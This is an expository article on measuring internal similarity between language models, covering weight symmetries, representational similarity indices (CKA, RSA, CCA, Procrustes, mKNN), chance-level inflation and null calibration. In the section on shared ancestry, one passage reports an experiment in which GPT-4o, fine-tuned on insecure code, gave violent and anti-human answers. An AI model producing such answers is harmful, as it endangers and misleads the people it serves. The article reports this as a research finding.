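# Measuring mechanistic similarity between two language models

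## What is compared when two models are compared internally

Two language models are mechanistically similar to the extent that they produce their outputs by the same internal computation. Researchers usually compare language models by giving them the same questions and comparing their answers. In an internal comparison, they measure how similar the models' activations (the numbers computed while producing an answer) or weights (the numbers set by training) are.

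In a typical case, a developer retires a model and trains a successor to have the same character, meaning the same values, traits and behavior across situations. The successor behaves like its predecessor on every test the developer can think of, and someone asks whether it is also the same internally. Users seem to care about more than capability. When OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o, many objected to losing a model they described as warmer or more familiar, and the company restored access. In *This Is So Claude!*, Loi (2026) takes the episode as a hint, though far from proof, that people become attached to a model's character.

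"The same inside" has no single meaning until someone specifies which internal things have to match. The weights are a poor choice, though they are the obvious one.

### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how likely each possible next token is. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the weights as implementing an algorithm, a series of steps that turns an input into an output.

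Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how one works. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of blocks, each with two layers: an attention layer, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. A last matrix turns the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

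Each layer reads from a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its result to that vector. An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at a given layer for a given input. Running a fixed set of sentences through the model and recording the activations at one layer gives a table with one row per sentence. This table is the model's representation at that layer.

A feature is a direction in activation space that researchers take to stand for one concept. The further an activation reaches along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Researchers look for directions because, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, a single neuron or attention head tends to respond to several kinds of thing. A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a given task. Beckmann and Butlin illustrate features and circuits with the prompt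 "Michael Jordan plays". Attention carries a *Michael* feature to the position of "Jordan", where an MLP combines the two names into a feature for the athlete and retrieves another for playing basketball. Attention then carries the basketball feature to the last position, where the model predicts "basketball". More generally, a mechanism is the internal computation by which a model produces an output, and it consists of parts and the causal relations between them.

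Training sets a model's weights in stages. Pretraining starts from random numbers and adjusts them until the model predicts the next token well across a very large amount of text. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and this is usually where an assistant gets its character. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) calls character training a critical component of industry post-training. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, often to make a small "student" that takes little compute resemble a large "teacher" (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023, *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*).

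The successor in the opening case might have started from its predecessor's weights, been trained only on its predecessor's outputs, or had a new pretraining run followed by the same character training. Its behaviour could be much the same in all three cases.

### Why weights cannot be compared number by number

Take a network with one input $x$, two hidden neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies the input by a weight, adds a constant, and passes the result on if it is positive (otherwise it passes on zero). Let model A be

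$$h_1 = \max(0,\, 2x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x - 1), \qquad y = 3h_1 - 4h_2.$$

For $x = 3$ the hidden neurons give 6 and 2, and the output is $18 - 8 = 10$. Now swap the two neurons, and let each take its incoming and outgoing connections along. Model B is

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x - 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, 2x), \qquad y = -4h_1 + 3h_2.$$

For $x = 3$ the hidden neurons give 2 and 6, and the output is again 10. The two models agree on every input because B computes the same sum with its terms in the other order.

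Listed in the same order (incoming weights, constants, outgoing weights), A has $(2, 1, 0, -1, 3, -4)$ and B has $(1, 2, -1, 0, -4, 3)$. The lists differ in every position, and their cosine similarity is about −0.65, compared with 1 for identical lists. Averaging the two models gives a network that outputs −4 at $x = 3$, where A and B both output 10.

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, define a symmetry as a change to the weights that alters the coordinates of the internal representations and leaves the network's function unchanged. For the MLP layer of a transformer, with incoming weights $W_1$, constants $b_1$, outgoing weights $W_2$ and any permutation matrix $P$, the swap becomes

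$$W_1' = W_1P, \qquad b_1' = b_1P, \qquad W_2' = P^\top W_2.$$

Ten hidden neurons can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders without changing the model's output, and real layers have thousands of neurons. Attention heads can be reordered in the same way. The weights inside a head can vary even more, because multiplying the query weights by any invertible matrix has no effect if the key weights are multiplied by its inverse transpose, though some methods of encoding word position restrict this.

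Such relabelling may account for much of the apparent distance between real models. Li and Shen trained symmetry transformations for both models in a pair, then averaged the transformed weights in varying proportions. Averaging hardly raised the error for language models with 160 million parameters, and raised it only a little for models with billions. But the transformations were trained to keep this error low, so the result shows that the two models have compatible versions, not that they compute the same thing.

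The residual stream also allows a change that mixes coordinates instead of reordering them. Suppose we replace every residual vector $x$ with $xG$, where $G$ is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection, which preserves lengths and angles). A layer that read the stream through a matrix $W$ now reads it through $G^\top W$, and receives the same input as before because $(xG)(G^\top W) = xW$. A layer that wrote to the stream through $W_{\text{out}}$ now writes through $W_{\text{out}}G$, so its contribution is in the new coordinates. The model's final output does not change.

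This works only if the same rotation is applied to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, including the embedding matrix at the start and the matrix that produces the probabilities at the end (*ARO*, 2026). The normalisation step between the stream and each layer must also give the same result whether it comes before or after the rotation. RMSNorm, a common version, meets this condition because it divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which a rotation doesn't change. The older LayerNorm generally doesn't, because it first subtracts the average of the entries, which singles out the direction in which all entries are equal (*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, 2026).

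A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Rotating $(3, 4)$ by 90 degrees counterclockwise gives $(-4, 3)$, and both vectors have a root mean square of about 3.54. LayerNorm sends both to $(-1, 1)$. If LayerNorm commuted with rotation, it would send $(-4, 3)$ to $(-1, -1)$.

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) gets around this by rewriting LayerNorm as a subtraction of the average followed by RMSNorm, and folding the subtraction into the neighbouring weight matrices. Both kinds of normalisation also have a learned multiplier for each coordinate. These multipliers tie the model to its axes, so they have to be folded into the neighbouring matrices too. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) works out which changes of coordinates still leave the model's outputs the same if the multipliers stay where they are. An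 RMSNorm model whose multipliers distinguish its coordinates allows any reordering of them and any pattern of sign flips, while a LayerNorm model allows any reordering but only a flip of all signs together. In Sweeney's tests on seven architectures, random changes of the allowed kind moved the output scores by at most 0.00013, while flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, moved them by more than 100.

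Coordinate 17 of one model may correspond to coordinate 203 of another with the sign reversed, so comparing 17 with 17 only measures how the coordinates happen to be numbered. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights are an exception, because they mostly keep their original numbering. In the families that Sweeney tested, between 96.2% and 100% of coordinates stayed in place. A successor with a new pretraining run does not keep the numbering. Between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, which were pretrained separately, no reordering of the full set of coordinates held up on new data, and at most a few per cent of coordinates had a stable partner.

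Activations have the same problem, because relabelling the weights also relabels the activations. Measures of representational similarity handle this by being invariant to certain changes, which means that those changes to a representation don't affect the score. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) say a measure should be invariant to exactly those changes under which two representations count as equivalent. Researchers partly have to decide which changes those are. For example, ignoring rotations seems right for most networks but wrong for a representation whose individual axes have meanings, such as a scale from dark to bright.

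### Five ways of being the same inside

Once raw weights are out of the running, researchers have several things left to compare, and they are different enough that "similar" means something else each time:

- The geometry can match. Inputs whose activations lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other, whatever the coordinates.
- The layers can be interchangeable. The early layers of one model, joined to the late layers of the other through a small trained map, still do the job.
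- The features can match, so that a concept with a direction of its own in one model has one in the other.
- The circuits can match: corresponding components, in corresponding causal roles, carry out a given task.
- The models can share ancestry. One model's weights descend from the other's, or both descend from a common source, through further training, merging or compression.

Of the properties compared, only ancestry concerns the models' history rather than their current state. The properties also differ in scope. A circuit is specific to a task, so two models may share a circuit for one task but not another, whereas a geometric score covers the inputs used to compute it.

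All five differ from having the same behaviour. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) gives a clear example, using transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six solutions directly into the transformers and generated 100 variants of each. Four solutions sort the list and check the result, and two use counting to detect duplicates. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate, so a test of accuracy would barely distinguish them, but comparing their representations did. On a similarity score from 0 to 1, sorting models averaged 0.43 with models that used other sorting methods and 0.01 with the counting models. Because these are toy networks with hand-written algorithms, they show that models can behave alike while using different mechanisms, but not how often training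 produces such models.

Klabunde and colleagues also warn that two models may agree on a test set because it is easy, yet diverge on unusual inputs. This applies directly to the developer with the successor model.

Shared ancestry does not guarantee shared behaviour. In an experiment that Beckmann and Butlin recount, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the resulting model gave violent and anti-human answers to questions unrelated to code, which the original model did not do. Developers can also at least try to give models with different weights the same character. Maiya and colleagues trained the same 11 personas, from humorous to malevolent, into three open-weight models.

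*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that if two representations contain exactly the same information about the input, they support the same answers on every task whose answer the input determines. The converse is false, because two models can discard different irrelevant details and still give the same answers. The theorem requires the information to be exactly the same, and it concerns what an ideal reader could extract from the representations, whereas a real model has only its own later layers to read them. A high similarity score on a finite set of prompts establishes neither that the information is identical nor what those layers can extract. In practice, each kind of sameness therefore needs its own evidence.

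### Two views of character

The most important parts of the definition of character as stable values, traits and manner of conduct across situations are "stable" and "across situations". Loi distinguishes a model's recurring phrases, and the public stereotype built on them, from a broader organisation of tendencies that would survive the removal of those phrases and show up in unfamiliar tasks. A successor could therefore reproduce every catchphrase of its predecessor and still lack its character. Sharing a character also does not mean being the same individual. On Loi's account, several models can share a character, and a single continuing conversation partner can lose the character it had.

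On the dispositional view, a character is a pattern in how a model would respond across familiar and unfamiliar situations. Two models with the same pattern share the same character, even if their weights, architectures or activations differ. Loi uses "character" in this sense.

On the mechanistic view, a model's character is the internal organisation that produces its pattern of responses, so two models that respond alike have different characters if their internal organisations differ. The natural evidence for this view is work on persona vectors, which are directions in activation space. The strength of a persona vector tracks a character trait, and researchers can alter the trait by changing that strength.

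## Similar geometry: the representational similarity indices

A model's activations for a set of inputs form a cloud of points, one per input. The cloud's geometry is its pattern of distances and angles, including which inputs lie close together and in which directions the cloud is longest. A representational similarity index is a single number that measures how well two models' geometries match. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues covers more than thirty such indices, which differ mainly in what counts as a match.

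### From text to a score

In nearly every study, researchers give both models the same $n$ texts and record the activations at a chosen layer of each. A layer produces one activation vector per token, so they pool each text's vectors into a single vector, for example by averaging. Stacking the pooled vectors as rows gives a matrix $X$ for one model and a matrix $Y$ for the other. Row $i$ of both matrices belongs to the same text, but the columns have no such correspondence, and their number may differ. Most indices also need centred matrices, obtained by subtracting each column's average from its entries. In the formulas below, $X$ and $Y$ are already centred.

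### Comparing relations among inputs: CKA and RSA

One way around the mismatched columns is to compare the inputs with each other inside each model, and then compare the results across models. The matrix $XX^\top$ holds the dot product of every pair of inputs in one model. $YY^\top$ holds the same for the other model and has the same size, whatever the models' widths. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) as an index for neural networks. In its linear version, CKA is the cosine between these two matrices, each read as one long list of numbers:

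$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. The second form gives the same number by summing the squared dot products of each column of $X$ with each column of $Y$.

Rotating a representation by an orthogonal matrix $G$ doesn't affect the score, because $(XG)(XG)^\top = XGG^\top X^\top = XX^\top$. A positive factor shared by all activations cancels in the division, and centring removes any constant vector added to them.

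Stretching some directions more than others changes CKA. Suppose we have four sentences, one for each combination of language (English or French) and topic (law or sport). Model A puts them at the corners of a square, $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$, with language on one axis and topic on the other. Model B uses the same layout but stretches the topic axis tenfold. The linear CKA between them is about 0.71. Both models separate the sentences along the same two axes, but CKA is below 1 because nearly all the distance between sentences in B comes from topic.

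Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is older and comes from neuroscience, where researchers wanted to compare brain recordings with each other and with models. It also starts from relations among inputs, usually distances:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho\Big(\big[d(x_i,x_j)\big]_{i<j},\ \big[d(y_i,y_j)\big]_{i<j}\Big).$$

The brackets hold the two models' lists of distances, one entry per pair of inputs, and $\rho$ is a correlation. Researchers often choose Spearman's correlation, which replaces every distance with its rank before correlating, so the score depends only on the order of the distances. If both models order the distances the same way, RSA is exactly 1, even if a distance of 4 in one model is 90 in the other.

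The name covers several different computations, though. *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (2023) compares lists of Euclidean distances by the cosine between them. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) measures distance as one minus the cosine and compares the lists using Spearman's correlation. For its word ratings, it computes distances between ten dimensions of meaning rather than between the 766 words.

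*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) measures the distance between two activation vectors as one minus their Pearson correlation. This is a common choice, but computing the correlation subtracts each vector's average over its coordinates, so rotating the activations can change the score, just as it can change the result of LayerNorm. Rotation doesn't change the score if Euclidean distance is used instead.

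### Allowing any linear map: the CCA family

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) works on the columns directly. It finds a weighted sum of $X$'s columns and a weighted sum of $Y$'s columns that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then finds the next best pair of sums, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and continues until the narrower representation has no directions left:

$$\rho_i=\max_{w_i,\,v_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw_i,\,Yv_i), \qquad \mathrm{CCA}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i,$$

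where $p$ is the smaller of the two widths. For the four sentences, CCA gives a perfect 1, because a weighted sum can undo the stretch. It gives 1 whenever an invertible linear map turns one representation into the other.

Raghu and colleagues, who brought CCA into the study of neural networks, made a decent argument that invertible linear maps shouldn't count as differences. The next layer's weight matrix could absorb any such map, as it can a rotation, without changing the network's output.

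Kornblith and colleagues disagree for two reasons, the more practical of which is a theorem. If a representation has at least as many coordinates as there are inputs, and the inputs' activations are linearly independent, then an invertible linear map can turn it into any other representation of that kind. An index unaffected by such maps must therefore give all these representations the same score. This is a serious problem for language models, because with 1,000 prompts and a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates, CCA would show a near-perfect match between two models that had nothing in common.

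Their other reason is that the length of a direction affects what a network learns, because gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns fastest along the directions in which the data vary most. Separately trained networks also tend to agree on their longest directions, and an index that ignores length misses this agreement. By contrast, rotating the activations a network trains on doesn't change the distribution of outcomes if the initial random weights favour no direction. Kornblith and colleagues therefore want an index to ignore rotations and uniform scaling but not every invertible map.

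The disagreement seems to be partly about what the index should measure. It makes sense to ignore every invertible map when measuring what information a suitably adjusted later layer could extract. But the stretch matters when measuring how strongly a model separates some inputs compared with others, as when a developer wants to know whether a successor gives more weight to rudeness than its predecessor did.

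Two variants of CCA are meant to reduce the influence of directions with little variance, which may be noise. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first drops the least variable directions in each model, usually keeping enough to account for 99% of the variance, and then runs CCA on the rest. Rotations still don't change the result, but other linear maps can, because stretching a direction can change whether SVCCA drops it.

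Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the directions but replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

$$\mathrm{PWCCA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j\big|\langle Xw_i,\,x_j\rangle\big|,$$

where $x_j$ is the $j$-th column of $X$. A canonical direction gets more weight if it accounts for more of the original coordinates. The weights come from only one of the models, so swapping the two can change the score. They also add up absolute values coordinate by coordinate, so rotating $X$ can change the score too.

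Linear CKA turns out to be a relative of CCA. Let $u_i$ be the unit vector that lists the inputs' positions along the $i$-th principal direction of $X$ (the principal directions are the perpendicular axes of the cloud, from longest to shortest), and let $\lambda_i$ be proportional to the variance along it. Let $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ be the same for $Y$. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

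Without the weights $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$, the sum in the numerator is $p$ times the average squared canonical correlation. CKA is in effect CCA with each direction weighted by its variance, so one or two directions with very high variance can largely determine its value.

### Rotating one model onto the other: Procrustes distance

The orthogonal Procrustes distance is perhaps the most literal of these indices. It is the gap that remains after rotating or reflecting one cloud to fit the other as well as possible:

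$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|XQ-Y\|_F=\sqrt{\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\|X^\top Y\|_*}.$$

The last term uses the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The second form also works when the models have different widths. A distance of 0 means a perfect fit. The distance depends on the scale of the matrices, so researchers often divide each centred matrix by its Frobenius norm first. The distance then ranges from 0 to $\sqrt{2}$.

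Unlike CKA, Procrustes distance is a true metric, so the distance from model A to model C can't exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. This helps when comparing a long line of successors. If each version is within 0.1 of the last on the same inputs, the fifth successor is within 0.5 of the original. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (Cloos, Yang and Cueva, 2024) notes that the arccosine of CKA is also a metric, so CKA allows the same reasoning once converted.

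### Counting shared neighbours: mKNN

Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) uses much less of the geometry. For each input $i$, let $N_X^k(i)$ be the set of the $k$ other inputs closest to it in one model, and $N_Y^k(i)$ the same in the other model. Then

$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X^k(i)\cap N_Y^k(i)|}{k}.$$

A score of 0.3 with $k=10$ means that the models share, on average, three of an input's ten nearest neighbours. The score depends only on which inputs are the nearest neighbours, not on how far away they are or how the other inputs are arranged. A related index, k-NN Jaccard similarity, divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of inputs that appear in at least one of the two neighbour sets, instead of by $k$. If two models share five of ten neighbours, mKNN gives 0.5 and Jaccard gives 5/15, or about 0.33.

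*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) uses a softer measure than mKNN. It finds each input's single nearest neighbour in one representation and looks up that neighbour's rank in the other. A neighbour that slips from first to second place changes the score very little, whereas it would count as a complete miss under mKNN at $k=1$.

The table shows which changes to one model's representation leave each score unchanged. RSA here compares Euclidean distances using Spearman's correlation, and mKNN also uses Euclidean distances.

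| Index | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | Any change that keeps the order of all distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | yes | yes | yes | no |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | only if the same directions survive the cut | no |
| PWCCA | no | yes | no | no |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no | no |
| Procrustes | yes | only after normalising | no | no |
| RSA | yes | yes | no | yes |
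| mKNN | yes | yes | no | yes |

Each "yes" is a choice to treat two representations as the same if they differ only in this way. Using CCA means treating models as similar if they encode the same information up to a linear map, while using mKNN means treating them as similar if they put the same inputs next to each other.

### Two examples in one dimension

With one-dimensional representations, every step can be done by hand. Linear CKA then equals the squared correlation between the two columns of numbers.

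In example (a), four inputs lie at 0, 1, 3 and 7 in one model and at 0, 1, 10 and 100 in the other. The six distances between inputs come in the same order in both models (1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 in the first and 1, 9, 10, 90, 99, 100 in the second), so every input has the same nearest neighbour, and mKNN and RSA are both 1. The correlation between the two sets of positions is about 0.948, which makes CKA about 0.90. CKA is below 1 because the last input is much further from the rest in the second model.

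In example (b), six inputs lie at 0, 1, 3, 20, 21 and 23 in one model and at 0, 3, 1, 20, 23 and 21 in the other. Both models have the same two clusters of three inputs, but two inputs in each cluster have swapped places. No input keeps its nearest neighbour, so mKNN with $k=1$ is 0. For instance, the first input is nearest to the second in one model and to the third in the other. CKA is about 0.97, higher than in example (a), because the gap between the clusters accounts for almost all the variance and both models have that gap.

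| Index | (a) Same order, stretched | (b) Same clusters, shuffled inside |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| RSA, Spearman | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| RSA, Pearson | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| RSA, cosine | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| mKNN, $k=1$ | 1 | 0 |
| mKNN, $k=2$ | 1 | 1 |

CKA and mKNN with $k=1$ rank the two pairs in opposite orders. With $k=2$ (last row), an input's neighbours are the other two members of its cluster, so the disagreement in (b) disappears. "Local" agreement is therefore well defined only for a given $k$. The three versions of RSA also differ on which pair is more similar.

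Something like example (b) seems to happen in real language models. Wu and Khosla compared 16 of them, from GPT-2 variants to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, using a version of RSA that can give more weight to nearby pairs of inputs. On web text, the ordinary score over all pairs averaged about 0.53. The score fell to about 0.31 when they kept only pairs in which one input was among the other's closest 20% in at least one model, and to near 0.10 when they narrowed this to the closest 0.5%. The models' representations largely place the same texts far apart, but they are much less similar in which texts they place close together.

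Some of that drop may be a statistical effect. Nearby pairs span a narrow range of distances, which tends to lower a correlation. Keeping pairs that are close in either model also includes pairs that are close in only one, and these lower the score. So 0.10 and 0.53 may have different baselines. But Wu and Khosla show with simulated data that the method doesn't always produce a drop. When two representations had identical structure within clusters but arranged the clusters differently, the local score was 1.00 and the overall score was 0.14.

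### What else goes into the number

Two similarity indices can be unaffected by the same changes and still rank model pairs differently. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 models of about 7 billion parameters. The four indices in its main comparison, including Procrustes and k-NN Jaccard, were all unaffected by rotations and uniform scaling. The average correlation between their rankings of the model pairs was only 0.35 on a set of commonsense questions and 0.65 on programming problems. On the commonsense questions, Falcon looked like an outlier by two of the indices, while GPT-J and OPT stood out more by the other two.

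The choice of inputs affected the results about as much as the choice of index. The similarity patterns on the commonsense questions and on the programming problems had an average correlation of 0.34. On the commonsense questions, GPT-J was about as similar to the other models as they were to each other, but on code it stood out as different. This isn't surprising, since the models had seen different amounts of code in training. A similarity score for two models is therefore incomplete without the inputs used to measure it.

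Wu and Khosla compared models while holding one property of the sentences fixed at a time. RSA scores averaged 0.48 over a varied set of sentences and 0.50 among paraphrases of the same sentence, but only 0.33 among sentences with the same grammatical form and different content. They point out that sentences in a broad sample of text differ mostly in topic. A high score on such a sample is therefore mainly evidence that two models sort topics alike, which is rarely the concern when a new model replaces a familiar assistant.

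Models also split text into tokens differently. A word may be one token in one model and three in another, so tables with one row per token wouldn't have matching rows. Klabunde and colleagues avoided this by using only the activation of the last token, which every model uses to predict what comes next. They also used fixed prompts rather than text generated by the models, because the two models would soon have been processing different texts. Wu and Khosla instead averaged over all tokens, which also gives one row per text.

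The choice between the last token and an average affects the measured similarity. Acevedo and colleagues tested pooling in DeepSeek-V3 by comparing its activations for one set of sentences with those for a matched set. When the matched sentences shared their grammar but not their meaning, concatenating the vectors of the last six tokens gave similarities above 0.7 at every layer, while averaging them gave lower similarities. When the matched sentences were paraphrases, averaging gave the higher similarities. Averaging discards word order, which carries much of the grammar but often differs between paraphrases. In informal tests, the last token alone showed similar but weaker patterns.

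Two models with 32 and 40 layers have 1,280 pairs of layers, so reporting a single similarity score requires a way to combine the scores for those pairs. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, computed linear CKA for every pair of layers in every pairing of 23 open-weight models, including each model with itself. They summarised the results first by averaging over all pairs of layers, and second by matching each layer with its most similar layer in the other model and averaging those scores.

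The plain average gives a model a score below 1 with itself, because its early layers differ from its late ones. The highest plain-average score in the study was 0.92, for phi-4 compared with itself. The best-match average gives every model a score of 1 with itself. The 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 scored lowest under both methods, with a plain average of 0.106 and a best-match average of 0.288. This is odd, because models from the same family mostly scored higher with each other, and it is a reason not to treat a low score as proof that two models are unrelated.

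Even "linear CKA on these inputs at these layers" can leave the number open. Cloos and colleagues went through the code of five research projects and found 12 different computations under the name CKA. They differed in three respects:

- The kernel is the function that measures how similar two inputs are within one model. Linear CKA uses the dot product. A common alternative, the radial basis function, falls off with distance and so gives nearby pairs more weight.
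- The estimator is the formula for the overlap between the two similarity matrices. The usual formula is biased when there are few inputs, and one correction leaves out each input's similarity to itself.
- The scoring is the form in which the result is reported, either as the cosine or as an angle.

On artificial data with 40 inputs and 20 coordinates, the variants gave widely different scores to the same pair of datasets, and no simple conversion between scales removed the differences. The choice of estimator matters most when a model has more coordinates than the study has inputs, which is normal for language models. It also affects the score two unrelated models would get by chance.

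Conclusions about which pairs are more similar can be more robust than the scores themselves. Potter and colleagues had their models play cooperative games, such as guessing a partner's secret word from a one-word hint. Pairs with higher CKA cooperated more successfully, but they produced less novel work in creative tasks such as writing stories together. The trend held across four variants of CKA and both ways of summarising the layers. It was strongest for similarity in the early layers, which the researchers think may reflect similar encoding of words and their meanings.

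## When a similarity score misleads

Linear CKA can suggest strong agreement between two unrelated models. If their activations were pure noise, they would still score roughly 0.80 with 1,000 inputs and 4,096 coordinates per activation.

### Similarity by chance

Suppose $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of two models of width $d$ on $n$ inputs, and every entry is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Linear CKA compares the matrices $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$. Their diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the activation vectors, all close to $d$. The other entries are dot products between the activation vectors for different inputs. These are positive as often as negative, and their squares average $d$.

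CKA's numerator multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. The off-diagonal products cancel on average, but the $n$ diagonal products are all positive:

$$\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle \approx n\cdot d\cdot d = nd^2.$$

In the denominator, the squared entries of each matrix add up to about $nd^2$ from the diagonal and $n^2d$ from everywhere else. Therefore

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d}=\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

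At width 4,096, the similarity score expected by chance is 0.80 with 1,000 inputs and 0.29 with 10,000. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 78,000 inputs. Doubling the width to 8,192 raises the chance score with 1,000 inputs from 0.80 to 0.89, so larger models can look more alike merely because they are wider.

We can't work out the chance score of a real comparison from the model's width alone, because real activations are not isotropic (they vary much more in some directions than in others). For Gaussian data with variances $\lambda_i$ along the principal directions, the same calculation gives a chance score of $D/(n+D)$, where $D=(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$ is an effective number of dimensions. If a few directions hold most of the variance, $D$ might be 50 in a model of width 4,096, and the chance score with 1,000 inputs would be about 0.05.

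Shuffling the inputs can expose a misleading similarity score. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) compared image-recognition networks with recordings of people's brains as they looked at the same pictures. They then shuffled the recordings so that each was paired with the wrong picture. For magnetic recordings of brain activity, ordinary centered kernel alignment (CKA) was the same before and after shuffling, and for brain scans it was only slightly higher with the correct pairing.

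Debiased CKA removes most of this problem by leaving out the diagonal entries, which produced the $nd^2$ above, and correcting the centring to match. Unrelated representations then score about 0 on average, though individual scores can be slightly negative. In the brain comparison, Murphy and colleagues found that debiased CKA was zero for shuffled data, slightly positive for correctly paired scans, and still zero for the magnetic recordings.

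The chance level of mKNN is much lower. For two unrelated models and $n$ inputs, the expected overlap is $k/(n-1)$, because each of an input's $k$ neighbours in one model has that probability of being among its $k$ neighbours in the other. This is about 0.01 for $k=10$ and 1,000 inputs, whatever the models' widths. RSA with a correlation averages 0 over all possible shuffles, because a correlation subtracts the mean from each list of distances. RSA with a cosine doesn't subtract the mean, so it gives a score close to 1 for unrelated wide random data, where the distances are all positive and nearly equal.

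### Picking the best layers

Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. This adds another source of chance similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that if chance scores have mean $\mu$ and typical spread $\sigma$, then the expected maximum over $M$ pairs of layers is at most

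$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for some constant $C$. This is an upper limit, and neighbouring layers resemble each other, so 1,280 pairs count for fewer than 1,280 independent attempts. The direction of the effect is clear, though. When Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated models made of random numbers, the best CKA was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with 2. The best-match average that Potter and colleagues used has the same weakness, since it also picks a maximum for each layer. In practice deeper models also tend to be wider, so the two kinds of inflation add up.

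### Calibrating against shuffled inputs

Null calibration corrects for both effects by rescaling a score against the values it takes when the pairing of inputs is random. To calibrate the score for one pair of layers, Gröger and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Compute the score $s$ with the correct pairing.
2. Shuffle the rows of $Y$, so that each text's activation in one model is paired with a random text's activation in the other, and compute the score again. Repeat this $K$ times. They use $K=200$.
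3. Sort all 201 scores, including the real one, from lowest to highest. For a 5% error rate, the threshold $\tau$ is the 191st, so the real score has to be among the ten highest to count as more than chance.
4. Rescale what lies above the threshold, where 1 is the index's maximum:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25. A raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes about 0.29, so the comparison with the lower raw score now ranks higher.

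If the reported number is a maximum over layers, the shuffled scores have to be maxima too. Each shuffle applies the same new order to all layers of the second model, and the maximum is recomputed over all pairs of layers. Calibrating each pair separately and then picking the best isn't enough, because with a 5% error rate, about 64 of 1,280 unrelated pairs would pass their own thresholds, and the maximum would come from one of those. In the simulations, this shortcut still gave inflated scores, while calibrating the maximum itself gave stable ones at every depth.

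The correction matters for published results: it removed most of the evidence from CKA, though not from mKNN, that representations converge as models grow.

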